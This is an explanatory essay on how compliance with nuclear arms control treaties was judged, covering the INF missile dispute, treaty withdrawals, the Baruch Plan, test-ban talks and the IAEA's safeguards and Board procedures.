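# Who judged compliance with nuclear arms treaties, and how the United States and Russia left them

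## Who decides whether a nuclear treaty has been kept?

A nuclear arms control treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on nuclear weapons, or on related missiles, bombers and defences. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating these limits in the late 1960s. They signed five agreements before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed three more between 1993 and 2010. Other treaties have many members. The largest is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Two European agreements, one on conventional forces and one on observation flights, contain no nuclear limits, but they came out of the same diplomacy and have a similar legal design.

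Washington and Moscow each decided for themselves whether the other was keeping their nuclear treaties. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes how each government gathered its own data and judged the other's compliance. No independent organisation collected data, settled disputes or enforced the rules, whereas two companies in a contract dispute could go to court. Under the NPT, an international agency inspects the treaty's members and makes findings about them, although it is not a court.

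### Four jobs and one missile

Holding a state to a treaty takes four separate jobs, though people often call them all "verification". The case of the 9M729, a Russian cruise missile, shows how they differ. A cruise missile flies under power like a small pilotless aircraft. The 9M729 was suspected of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

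Monitoring means collecting information about another party's actions. In the treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987), each side agrees to use its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors (its "national technical means"), and not to interfere with the other's sensors or conceal things from them. According to the United States, Russia fired a cruise missile from a fixed launcher to a distance of more than 500 kilometres, and also tested a missile, though never to a forbidden distance, from the road-mobile launcher on which it later deployed the 9M729.

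Deciding whether those observations showed a violation required verification, which means checking a party's conduct against the treaty using such information and any agreed inspections. The treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft and the launcher was used only for tests, but the party could not then put the same missile on a truck. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance the missile could fly before running out of fuel, however short its actual test flights. The dispute therefore depended on whether the missile tested from the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the truck. The United States concluded that it was, while Russia apparently insisted that the long-range test had involved a different missile.

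Inspectors might have helped, but their right to make routine inspections under the INF Treaty lapsed in 2001, after 13 years. The treaty had allowed each side 20 a year at first, then 15, then ten. Its negotiators had never aimed for certainty. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that he had high but not perfect confidence of catching a militarily meaningful deployment. Podvig and Woolf treat that as the working standard, under which verification should detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond.

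The next step is the compliance judgement, the decision that a party has or has not kept the treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly declared Russia in violation of the INF Treaty. Russia denied it and judged itself compliant. Podvig and Woolf write that such assessments are almost always a matter of judgement and sometimes rest on political rather than technical grounds. Adjudication is a binding judgement by a body independent of the parties, such as a court or an arbitral tribunal. The INF Treaty did not provide for it. The treaty's Special Verification Commission was a consultative commission, a standing body of the parties' own delegates that discusses disputes and decides only by agreement.

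*Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019), a paper on weapons of mass destruction, defines enforcement as action to induce or force compliance, ranging from technical help to sanctions. The United States chose a response at the severe end of that range. In December 2018 it announced that Russia was in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a violation serious enough that treaty law lets the other party suspend or end the treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

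Dunworth counts lawful withdrawal as an enforcement measure, but Lewis (2026) points out in *The Crises Testing Arms Control* that a state that leaves a treaty also gives up the mechanisms for enforcing it. The 9M729 case supports Lewis's point. A threat to withdraw may push a violator back into compliance, but once the United States had left the INF Treaty, the treaty's ban no longer applied to the missile.

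The United States and Russia each did all four jobs for themselves. The United States monitored Russia with its own sensors, its analysts compared the findings with the treaty's terms, its officials declared a breach, and its president ended the treaty. Russia ran its own version of the same process and reached the opposite conclusion. States can instead hand one or two of these jobs to an outside body and keep the rest, which is roughly what the members of the NPT did.

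### Seven treaties

The "strategic" arms in the names of several of these treaties are the long-range weapons that the United States and Russia can use to strike each other's territory: intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against strategic missiles. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty limited tanks and other conventional weapons.

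All seven treaties let a party leave after a period of notice. The NPT requires three months' notice, according to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. New START, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also required three months. The CFE Treaty requires at least 150 days, according to the text published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The ABM Treaty required six months, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), and so did the INF Treaty.

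| Treaty (year signed) | What it limited | Parties | Where disputes went | Notice period | How and when it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968) | Spread of nuclear weapons to further states | Nearly all states | International Atomic Energy Agency for inspections; no court | Three months | Still in force; extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| ABM (1972) | Missile defences: two sites a side, one after a 1974 protocol | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | Standing Consultative Commission | Six months | United States withdrew, 13 June 2002 |
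| INF (1987) | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (total ban) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia and other successor states) | Special Verification Commission | Six months | United States withdrew, 2 August 2019 |
| CFE (1990) | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | 30 states | Joint Consultative Group | 150 days | Russia suspended it in 2007 and withdrew in 2023; NATO members then suspended it |
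| START (1991) | Strategic arms: 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers a side | United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | Six months | Expired, December 2009 |
| Open Skies (1992) | No weapons; opened members' territory to unarmed observation flights | More than 30 states | Open Skies Consultative Commission | Six months | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021; in force among the rest |
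| New START (2010) | Strategic arms: 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | United States, Russia | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Three months | Russia suspended it in February 2023; expired 5 February 2026 |

The Soviet break-up complicates the "parties" column. START gained three members besides Russia, and the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* lists all three as full parties. The United States counted twelve successor states to the INF Treaty, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, though only four of them took an active part.

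Some of these treaties ended without a dispute over cheating. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build a defence that the treaty prohibited. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) ties the withdrawal to the Ground-Based Midcourse Defense, a system for intercepting long-range missiles. START expired. The two governments had, however, long accused each other of breaching the Open Skies Treaty, The Moscow Times (2021) reported. The United States started its six-month countdown to leaving that treaty on 22 May 2020, according to Frank's *An Open Question* (2020).

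### Each state judges for itself

For nuclear treaties, as for any others, international law has no supreme body that decides disputes and punishes breaches, and no automatic route to a court. Dunworth notes that states may write whatever compliance mechanisms they like into a treaty, so long as these fit general international law. If they write none, each state judges for itself whether the other has kept its word, and acts on that judgement.

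A dispute about airlines illustrates the rule. In 1978 the United States concluded that France had broken an air services agreement and moved to bar some French flights. An arbitral tribunal found that the United States had not acted wrongly. It held that, unless a treaty provides otherwise, each state establishes for itself where it stands legally towards other states. The American step was a countermeasure, an act that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits in response to another state's breach. The tribunal existed only because both governments had agreed to arbitration.

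A state can misjudge whether another has broken a treaty, and if it retaliates against a breach that never happened, it breaks the treaty itself. Without an agreed tribunal, nobody has the authority to decide whether the original breach occurred. New START is a clear example. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, meaning that it would stop carrying it out without withdrawing from it. That June the State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and listed its countermeasures, which included withholding data and revoking inspectors' visas. In February 2026 a Russian delegate in Geneva still maintained that American conduct had been a material breach and that the suspension fully complied with international law. Dunworth thinks it is not absolutely clear that the law permits countermeasures under an arms control treaty at all.

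### Why nobody could simply sue

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court in The Hague that hears disputes between states, is the obvious candidate for an outside judge. It can rule on a dispute only if both sides have consented. A state can consent in a treaty clause, for a single dispute, or in advance by declaring under Article 36(2) of the Court's statute that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction generally. A state can use its declaration to bring a case only against a state that has also made one.

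The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, ran into this rule when it filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had failed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, as Article VI of the NPT and customary law required. Only the United Kingdom was both a member of the NPT and subject to the Court's general jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, China and France had not accepted that jurisdiction. India and Pakistan had, but they had never joined the NPT. In 2016 the Court dismissed the British case on another ground, finding that no legal dispute had existed between the two governments when the Marshall Islands filed.

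The INF Treaty had no clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so neither the United States nor Russia could have taken the dispute over the 9M729 missile there without the other's agreement. Some weapons treaties do have such clauses, but they can add little. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its members to refer a dispute to the ICJ "by mutual consent", and no member ever has.

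The UN Security Council can act without such consent on a breach that threatens international peace. But it is a political body, and the United States and Russia each hold a veto, so it cannot judge between them.

### Two families

The treaties in the table fall into two groups. In the larger group, the parties run everything themselves. The ABM Treaty's commission could "consider questions concerning compliance" and receive whatever information either side chose to volunteer, but it could not impose sanctions. Under the INF Treaty, either side could call a meeting to "resolve" compliance questions, but the treaty provided no way to do so if the two disagreed. The CFE Treaty had the same weakness even with 30 members, because its Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, which the treaty defines as no objection from any member. An accused state could therefore block a finding against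 itself.

Podvig and Woolf still rate these commissions highly for routine business. Delegates resolved many technical problems there, and sometimes serious ones, when both governments wanted a solution. But a commission made up of the treaty parties stops working when one of them stays away. *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced in Moscow* (Felgenhauer 2015) reported that Russia quit the CFE group in March 2015, and by early 2023 NATO governments were complaining that Russia would not convene the New START commission either.

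The NPT is almost the only treaty in the other family. Its Article III obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. An outside body therefore does the monitoring and verification, and its findings can go to the Security Council. But the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, because they had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, owe no safeguards under Article III. No inspector checks their promise to negotiate disarmament either, and the Marshall Islands was trying to fill that gap.

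Members of the NPT also kept the decision to leave. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and gives the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal and has since tested nuclear weapons. Lewis reports that many governments, particularly in the European Union, still do not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and no court has ruled on it.

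## Why did negotiators not create an outside judge?

In June 1946, the United States asked the United Nations to create an authority that would run the world's atomic industry, with guaranteed punishment for any state that cheated. The Soviet Union refused. Over the next half-century, the two governments negotiated about nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons, and each time at least one of them objected to letting outsiders judge its compliance.

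### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), described an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect all others. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for offences that included possessing a bomb illegally, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully obstructing its work.

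Baruch insisted that the five permanent members of the Security Council should not be able to use their vetoes to protect a state that broke its promise on atomic weapons. He argued that once the Authority had built plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

This demand was Baruch's own addition. He had taken most of his plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study that left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that Baruch finished his speech to warm approval, but that delegates then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

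Baruch proposed an agency rather than a court. According to press accounts in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the agency would report serious violations to the treaty's members and the United Nations, and the treaty would bar any veto on behalf of a wilful violator. In practice, a majority of governments would probably have decided whether a country had broken the treaty.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later. He wanted states to ban the production and use of atomic weapons first and work out how to check the ban afterwards. *The politics of verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes this as the first important American-Soviet argument over disarmament. The United States regarded a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while the Soviet Union regarded control without disarmament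 as espionage. Baruch's proposed sequence also favoured the United States, which would have kept its bombs until the whole system was working.

On 30 December the Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko complained that the passages on the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter. In the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he called the American proposals one-sided and accused their sponsors of seeking a monopoly for one country. A month later he said that the control body would have a majority capable of one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not count on that majority's goodwill, according to the press report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*.

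Gromyko had reason to defend the veto, since he had just lost a vote ten to nothing. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, a law article from the period, describes the veto as a great comfort to Moscow against a usually hostile Security Council majority. Gromyko said that violators should not go unpunished. According to the United Nations record of the debate, another delegate replied that punishment could not then depend on the will of a single permanent member. The reply was logical, but it was unlikely to reassure the Soviet government, which expected to be the one accused.

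Different wording might not have helped. According to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive, Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. If so, Moscow would have refused anyway, and the veto gave it a respectable argument for doing so.

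### Two governments and the World Court

That same summer, in August 1946, the United States accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, but it excluded disputes over essentially domestic matters "as determined by the United States of America". The Senate had added those last words at the urging of Senator Tom Connally. They made the exception self-judging, meaning that the United States would decide for itself whether it applied. Because a state may rely on the limits in its opponent's declaration, any government the United States sued could invoke the same exception. The United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its acceptance, after Nicaragua had sued it for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting rebels.

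The Soviet Union never accepted the Court's general jurisdiction. When it signed the Genocide Convention in 1949, it rejected the clause that sent disputes to the Court and insisted that each case needed the consent of every party to the dispute.

Two months after Baruch demanded that no state be able to block its own punishment, the United States reserved a right to keep cases from the International Court of Justice. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history of the test-ban talks, traces this inconsistency to the American campaign for the League of Nations and the later refusal to join it. American leaders imagined a world with powerful international institutions but were very reluctant to give up any sovereignty to them.

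### Who would run the test-ban commission?

The next serious attempt to create an international control body began in Geneva on 31 October 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union started negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists from both sides had agreed that summer on the basic parts of a detection network. Moscow at first wanted to leave control out of the main agreement. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, compared the Western approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. But by the end of November he had accepted that the treaty itself must contain the basic rules on control. Jacobson and Stein describe two very different ideas of the organisation that would apply those rules.

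| | Western design, 1958 | Soviet design, 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | A small commission, including the three nuclear powers, and a conference of all parties | No conference of parties |
| Chief executive | One | None |
| Staff | International | Equal numbers from East and West at headquarters; local citizens at each detection post, with one "controller" from the other side |
| Decisions | Mostly automatic, on technical criteria, or by some form of majority vote | Agreement of all three nuclear powers on anything important |
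| If a state refused an investigation | Left vague, though the organisation should be able to obtain firm proof | The commission would report the disagreement to the parties and the Security Council |

Neither side proposed a judge. The organisation the West wanted would have gathered evidence, by visiting the site of a suspicious tremor if necessary, but Western delegates were unclear about what would happen next. According to Jacobson and Stein, the West feared an organisation that the East could obstruct, and the East feared one that the West could turn against it.

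Before Christmas, the negotiators agreed on a single Administrator and a commission of seven, with three permanent seats for the nuclear powers and four elected ones. The British delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, assured Tsarapkin that the Administrator could not order an inspection of a suspicious underground event without the commission's specific instruction. But the negotiators did not settle how the commission would vote, so it was unclear whether the Soviet Union could block an inspection of its own territory. This question became more important in January 1959, when the American delegation reported that underground tests in Nevada had shown explosions to be harder to identify than the scientists had believed. More doubtful tremors would mean more inspections.

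When the talks resumed in March 1961, the Soviet delegation withdrew its consent to a single Administrator. It demanded three, one each from the West, the communist states and the neutral countries, who could act only by agreement. The press called this the troika, after the Russian team of three horses. Time's *The Three Horses* traced the idea to the Congo crisis of 1960, in which the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, had outmanoeuvred the Soviets. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev responded by demanding three secretaries-general, and his diplomats then made similar demands in other negotiations. Khrushchev told President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961 that there was no such thing as a neutral person.

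The Congo explains why Moscow wanted three administrators, but the Soviet wish for a veto was older. Moscow had complained about hostile majorities in 1947 and asked for three-power agreement in 1958. Some American officials suspected that the troika was simply a way to stall. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, concluded in an April 1961 memorandum that the Soviet negotiators intended "to avoid a prompt conclusion" of the treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

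The three governments were finally able to sign a treaty in August 1963 because they dropped the organisation. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could watch for explosions with its own instruments. Underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders. The treaty included a withdrawal clause but no commission, inspectors or court.

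Senator Albert Gore had suggested much the same to President Eisenhower in November 1958, beginning with a halt to atmospheric tests, which he said national detection systems could already monitor. Eisenhower's officials had by then considered and rejected a partial ban, partly because many in the State Department strongly wanted the world to see an international control system at work. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) hoped that a test ban would "open up" the Soviet Union, so Moscow had some basis for suspecting that control was partly a cover for intelligence work.

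### Private consultation, and no vote on guilt

By the early 1970s, satellites had made foreign inspectors less necessary. In the 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements, including the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own sensors. They agreed to take doubts about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, whose delegates met in private.

The fullest explanation for the lack of an outside judge comes from two American officials who worked on later treaties. In *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties*, Graham and Ifft (1991) call such treaties "self-enforcing" and say that neither government found third-party mediation appealing, because the disputes touched each country's national security and showing the evidence to outsiders could reveal how intelligence agencies had obtained it. Graham and Ifft were writing 19 years after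 the SALT agreements, and their account does not establish what the negotiators told each other in 1972.

The United States went further in the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty open to every state. A footnote in its 1984 draft said that nobody should put a fact-finding report to a vote or take any decision on whether a party was complying. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, found the same wording in every version of the negotiating text until the eve of the final draft. Although the finished convention allows the conference of its members to "review compliance", Washington maintained that members could discuss the matter but that each state must make the final judgement. American negotiators were now objecting to any collective finding of guilt, although Baruch had wanted to stop a guilty state from blocking its punishment. Dorn and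 Scott expected the convention's governing bodies to make such findings anyway, and thought states would treat them as legally authoritative.

### The reasons negotiators gave

The best documented reason is Soviet distrust of supposed neutrals, which Gromyko stated in 1947 and Khrushchev in 1961. The West's automatic majority in the early United Nations justified that distrust, but it cannot be the whole explanation. By the 1970s dozens of newly independent states had joined and the West had lost its majority, yet Moscow did not ask for a tribunal in the SALT talks. The two governments could also have copied ordinary arbitration, in which each side picks an arbitrator and the two agree on a third.

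The Soviet fear of espionage was reasonable too. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft could photograph each other's territory. SIPRI cites documents showing that the United States then had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about the targets, which the flights would have supplied. This was a reason to object to inspectors, but a court that heard only evidence the parties chose to bring would not need to send anyone into the Soviet Union.

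The United States, by contrast, worried about exposing its intelligence. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft agrees that intelligence agencies can never share everything, but suggests that a government could point international inspectors towards a suspicious site without revealing how it knew. Governments have occasionally disclosed more than that, as when the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson showed reconnaissance photographs at the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis. An inspector can follow up a tip by visiting the site, but a court needs evidence that the accused state can see and answer. Closed hearings might have reduced the problem, but only if both governments trusted the judges to keep their secrets.

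Reluctance to be bound probably explains more than secrecy or distrust. It fits both governments and every decade of the record. It also fits the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the United States proposed letting inspectors investigate and objected only to a collective judgement on what they found. Officials also showed this reluctance in remarks they made when they were not defending a position. When a senator doubted that Americans would want communists walking around their defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, conceded that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like to see Soviet colonels in its secret workshops.

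SIPRI warns against taking any of the stated reasons at face value, because both sides made proposals they expected the other to reject. In the first SALT negotiations, President Nixon told his delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance of being accepted.

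### Vague words

Vague treaty language may help explain why negotiators did not create an outside judge. This is an inference from the record, as Graham and Ifft describe the vagueness in detail but do not offer it as an explanation. Their best example is SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force. The United States wanted to ban the encryption of telemetry, the signals a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides settled on banning encryption that "impedes verification", without agreeing on what would count. The Soviet Union later encrypted more of its signals, the United States alleged a violation, and Moscow replied that it was not impeding verification.

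A judge in that case would have had to answer a question that the negotiators had left open because they could not agree on it. The Americans had knowingly chosen vague wording because they believed the alternative was no rule at all. Giving the clause to a court would have meant accepting in advance whichever reading the court preferred, which neither side had been willing to do during the negotiations.

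Vague treaty language is, on its own, a poor reason for having no judge, since courts routinely interpret badly drafted contracts. Some of the vagueness was accidental. The 1963 test ban prohibited underground explosions that caused "radioactive debris" to cross a border. American lawyers read the English word as including gas, while the equally valid Russian word refers to particles. Years of accusations and denials followed. A tribunal could have settled that dispute without exposing anyone's secrets.

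### After detection

In January 1961, while the test-ban talks were stalled, the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. As Roberts (2001) explains in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that governments were focusing on detecting violations, but a state that plans to cheat also considers what will happen if it gets caught. If it thinks it can discourage, dodge or absorb the response, even a very good inspection system will not deter it.

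Iklé considered the possible responses to a violation and found most of them weak. People around the world soon forget a violation. Economic sanctions are hard to sustain because the injured government usually has other policies it does not want to endanger. If a military response only restores the old balance, the cheater gains if nobody notices and loses nothing if caught. To deter cheating, the injured side must be visibly ready to go further, which means paying for extra weapons and risking a faster arms race.

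A strong argument against an outside judge is that it could not have enforced its rulings, though nobody in the negotiations seems to have relied on this argument. If the penalty for cheating is the other side's rearmament, a court can neither impose it nor spare anyone the burden. Baruch had tried to solve the problem with automatic penalties, but he never explained how anyone would impose them on a state with an atomic arsenal. The International Court of Justice has no police force either, yet governments still take border disputes to it. The lack of an enforcer limits what a verdict can do, but it does not explain why states would refuse to hear one.

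Roberts argues that Iklé meant his title as a real question and tried to answer it, though opponents of arms control sometimes quote it as proof that treaties between enemies are useless. One of Iklé's conditions favours outsiders: evidence of a violation must "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", because otherwise voters and allies will not support an expensive response. Roberts thinks the United States often failed to meet this condition in later decades. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic weapons, which it called "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many friendly governments did not believe the accusation, and some concluded that they could not trust American evidence.

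### The case for stronger institutions

Dorn and Scott noted in 2000 that hardly any government admits to breaking a disarmament treaty. Even North Korea claimed to be in full compliance while it was keeping inspectors out in the early 1990s. Without an impartial body, the accused state's adversaries end up judging its excuses. Dorn and Scott wanted treaties to require recourse to courts such as the International Court of Justice, with proportionate penalties that would follow automatically from a finding of violation. At the time, no multilateral disarmament treaty required its members to take their disputes to that Court.

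Sur (1994) argues in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations* that if each party judges compliance for itself, a state that believes itself the victim will tend to retaliate alone and in its own interest. In Sur's view, a common procedure produces a judgement that binds all the parties, who can then act together to protect the treaty.

That argument is much stronger for a treaty with many members, most of which have no satellites and few weapons analysts, than for a treaty between two superpowers, which has no wider membership to rally. Ifft asks how a country such as Bolivia could judge technical allegations about Iran's nuclear activities. In principle the United States expects Bolivia to decide for itself, but in practice smaller states depend on the treaty's own organisation. Ifft adds that after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that it then failed to find, most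 of the world would believe a respected international body over any single government.

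## What does the Non-Proliferation Treaty have in place of a court?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an outside body of the kind Ifft had in mind. The agency is based in Vienna and predates the treaty, as its founding Statute took effect in 1957. In October 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before and had reached conclusions about 179 states, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). A country such as Bolivia could never gather that information itself. Thirty-five governments, rather than the inspectors, make the final decision by vote on whether a state has broken its obligations, and they can send the case to the Security Council.

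### From an anomaly to the Security Council

Every NPT member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements is the agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Iran's agreement, reproduced by the IAEA (1974), has been in force since 15 May 1974.

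The state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. For each accounting area, the inspectors report how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. An anomaly can be a discrepancy larger than the measurement error, or nuclear material in a place where the state has declared none, such as the traces of uranium that inspectors found at several sites in Iran.

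INFCIRC/153 also addresses earlier negotiators' worries that inspectors would be biased and that secrets would leak. A state can object to a particular inspector and ask for another, although the agency's Board of Governors can step in if repeated refusals hinder inspections. The agency must keep what it learns confidential, and it may give the Board only as much specific information as the agency's work requires.

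Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out what should happen to an anomaly that looks like a breach:

1. The inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board.
3. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred. If it has, the Board calls on the state to put it right at once.
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
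5. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of equipment and material. The agency's full membership can also suspend the state's rights by a two-thirds vote.

The Security Council can then order the state to comply and impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution.

The outgoing Board gives 13 of the 35 seats to the countries most advanced in atomic technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22 by region. Each governor has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority of those voting decides most questions. The Board judges compliance, but not as a court would, because its governors represent governments that may be accusers or allies of the state in question. The agency's staff, by contrast, may not take instructions from any government.

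A majority can find a state in breach over its objections, as Baruch wanted, but a single permanent member of the Security Council can still block the punishment, which he wanted to prevent.

### What the Board has to find

Neither the Statute nor INFCIRC/153 defines non-compliance. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements*, note that the word does not appear in INFCIRC/153. The agency's staff had put a reference to compliance in their draft of paragraph 19, but it was removed after consultations with member states.

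Under the final paragraph 19, the Board can act once it concludes that the agency cannot rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Board does not have to prove a diversion, just as an auditor who cannot find the receipts can refuse to sign the accounts without proving theft. The Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

The Statute says that the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, while paragraph 19 says only that it "may". In practice the Board has treated reporting as a separate political choice, and has sometimes waited months after a finding before deciding to report.

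Fisher and Mayhew count six states that the agency had reported to the Council by 2023.

| State | Year | What came to light | How the Board treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | A secret weapons programme, partly hidden beside declared facilities | Non-compliance |
| Romania | 1992 | Undeclared plutonium work in 1985, which the new government asked the agency to investigate | For information only |
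| North Korea | 1993 | Discrepancies between its declarations and the inspectors' results | Non-compliance |
| Libya | 2004 | Secret enrichment work and weapon-design documents | For information only |
| Iran | 2006 | Undeclared nuclear activities | Non-compliance |
| Syria | 2011 | An undeclared reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | Non-compliance |

In other cases the Board knew of a violation but did not report it, apparently because the state fixed the problem quickly, cooperated well or caused the governors little concern. Fisher and Mayhew suspect that the vagueness may be deliberate, and they see some use in it because the cases have differed so much. But it also lets any state that the Board reports blame politics rather than its own conduct.

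### The arbitration clause and its exception

INFCIRC/153 contains something close to a court. Under paragraph 22, either the state or the agency can take an unsettled dispute about their agreement to a tribunal of three arbitrators, whose decisions bind both sides. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can appoint one, so neither can block the tribunal by refusing to take part.

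No treaty between Washington and Moscow in the table above had an arbitration clause like this one. But the clause covers any dispute "except a dispute with regard to a finding by the Board under paragraph 19", or an action the Board takes because of such a finding. A state that the Board has accused can take almost any dispute to arbitration, but not the most important one, which is over the Board's finding. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand urgent action from the state while arbitration on another dispute is under way.

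According to Fisher and Mayhew, the negotiators discussed whether arbitrators should hear disputes about possible diversion. The agency's staff proposed excluding these disputes from arbitration, and member states agreed because they did not want arbitration to weaken the Board. Their concern was reasonable, since a state building a bomb could have used the months of a hearing to finish it. Still, the negotiators could have let the Board act first and the tribunal review its finding afterwards.

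By 2023 neither the agency nor any state had used the clause. Fisher and Mayhew suggest it could be used when a state obstructs inspectors for a long time, but they also see why nobody has tried. Losing a case would damage the agency's credibility, and a win by a state might encourage others to bring cases in bad faith.

Article XVII of the IAEA Statute sends unsettled disputes about the Statute to the ICJ unless the parties agree on another method. It is broader than the Chemical Weapons Convention's clause, which requires mutual consent each time, but it does not cover disputes about the NPT. Only states can be parties to a case before the Court, so an accused government could not sue the agency itself. The Board may ask the Court for a non-binding advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises the request.

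### Iran

Iran has been through the whole procedure twice. The Board found it in non-compliance in September 2005, after years of argument over undeclared nuclear work, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it refused, passed a series of sanctions resolutions (Arms Control Today, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme, including a 3.67 per cent cap on uranium enrichment. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and the sanctions came back in 2025.

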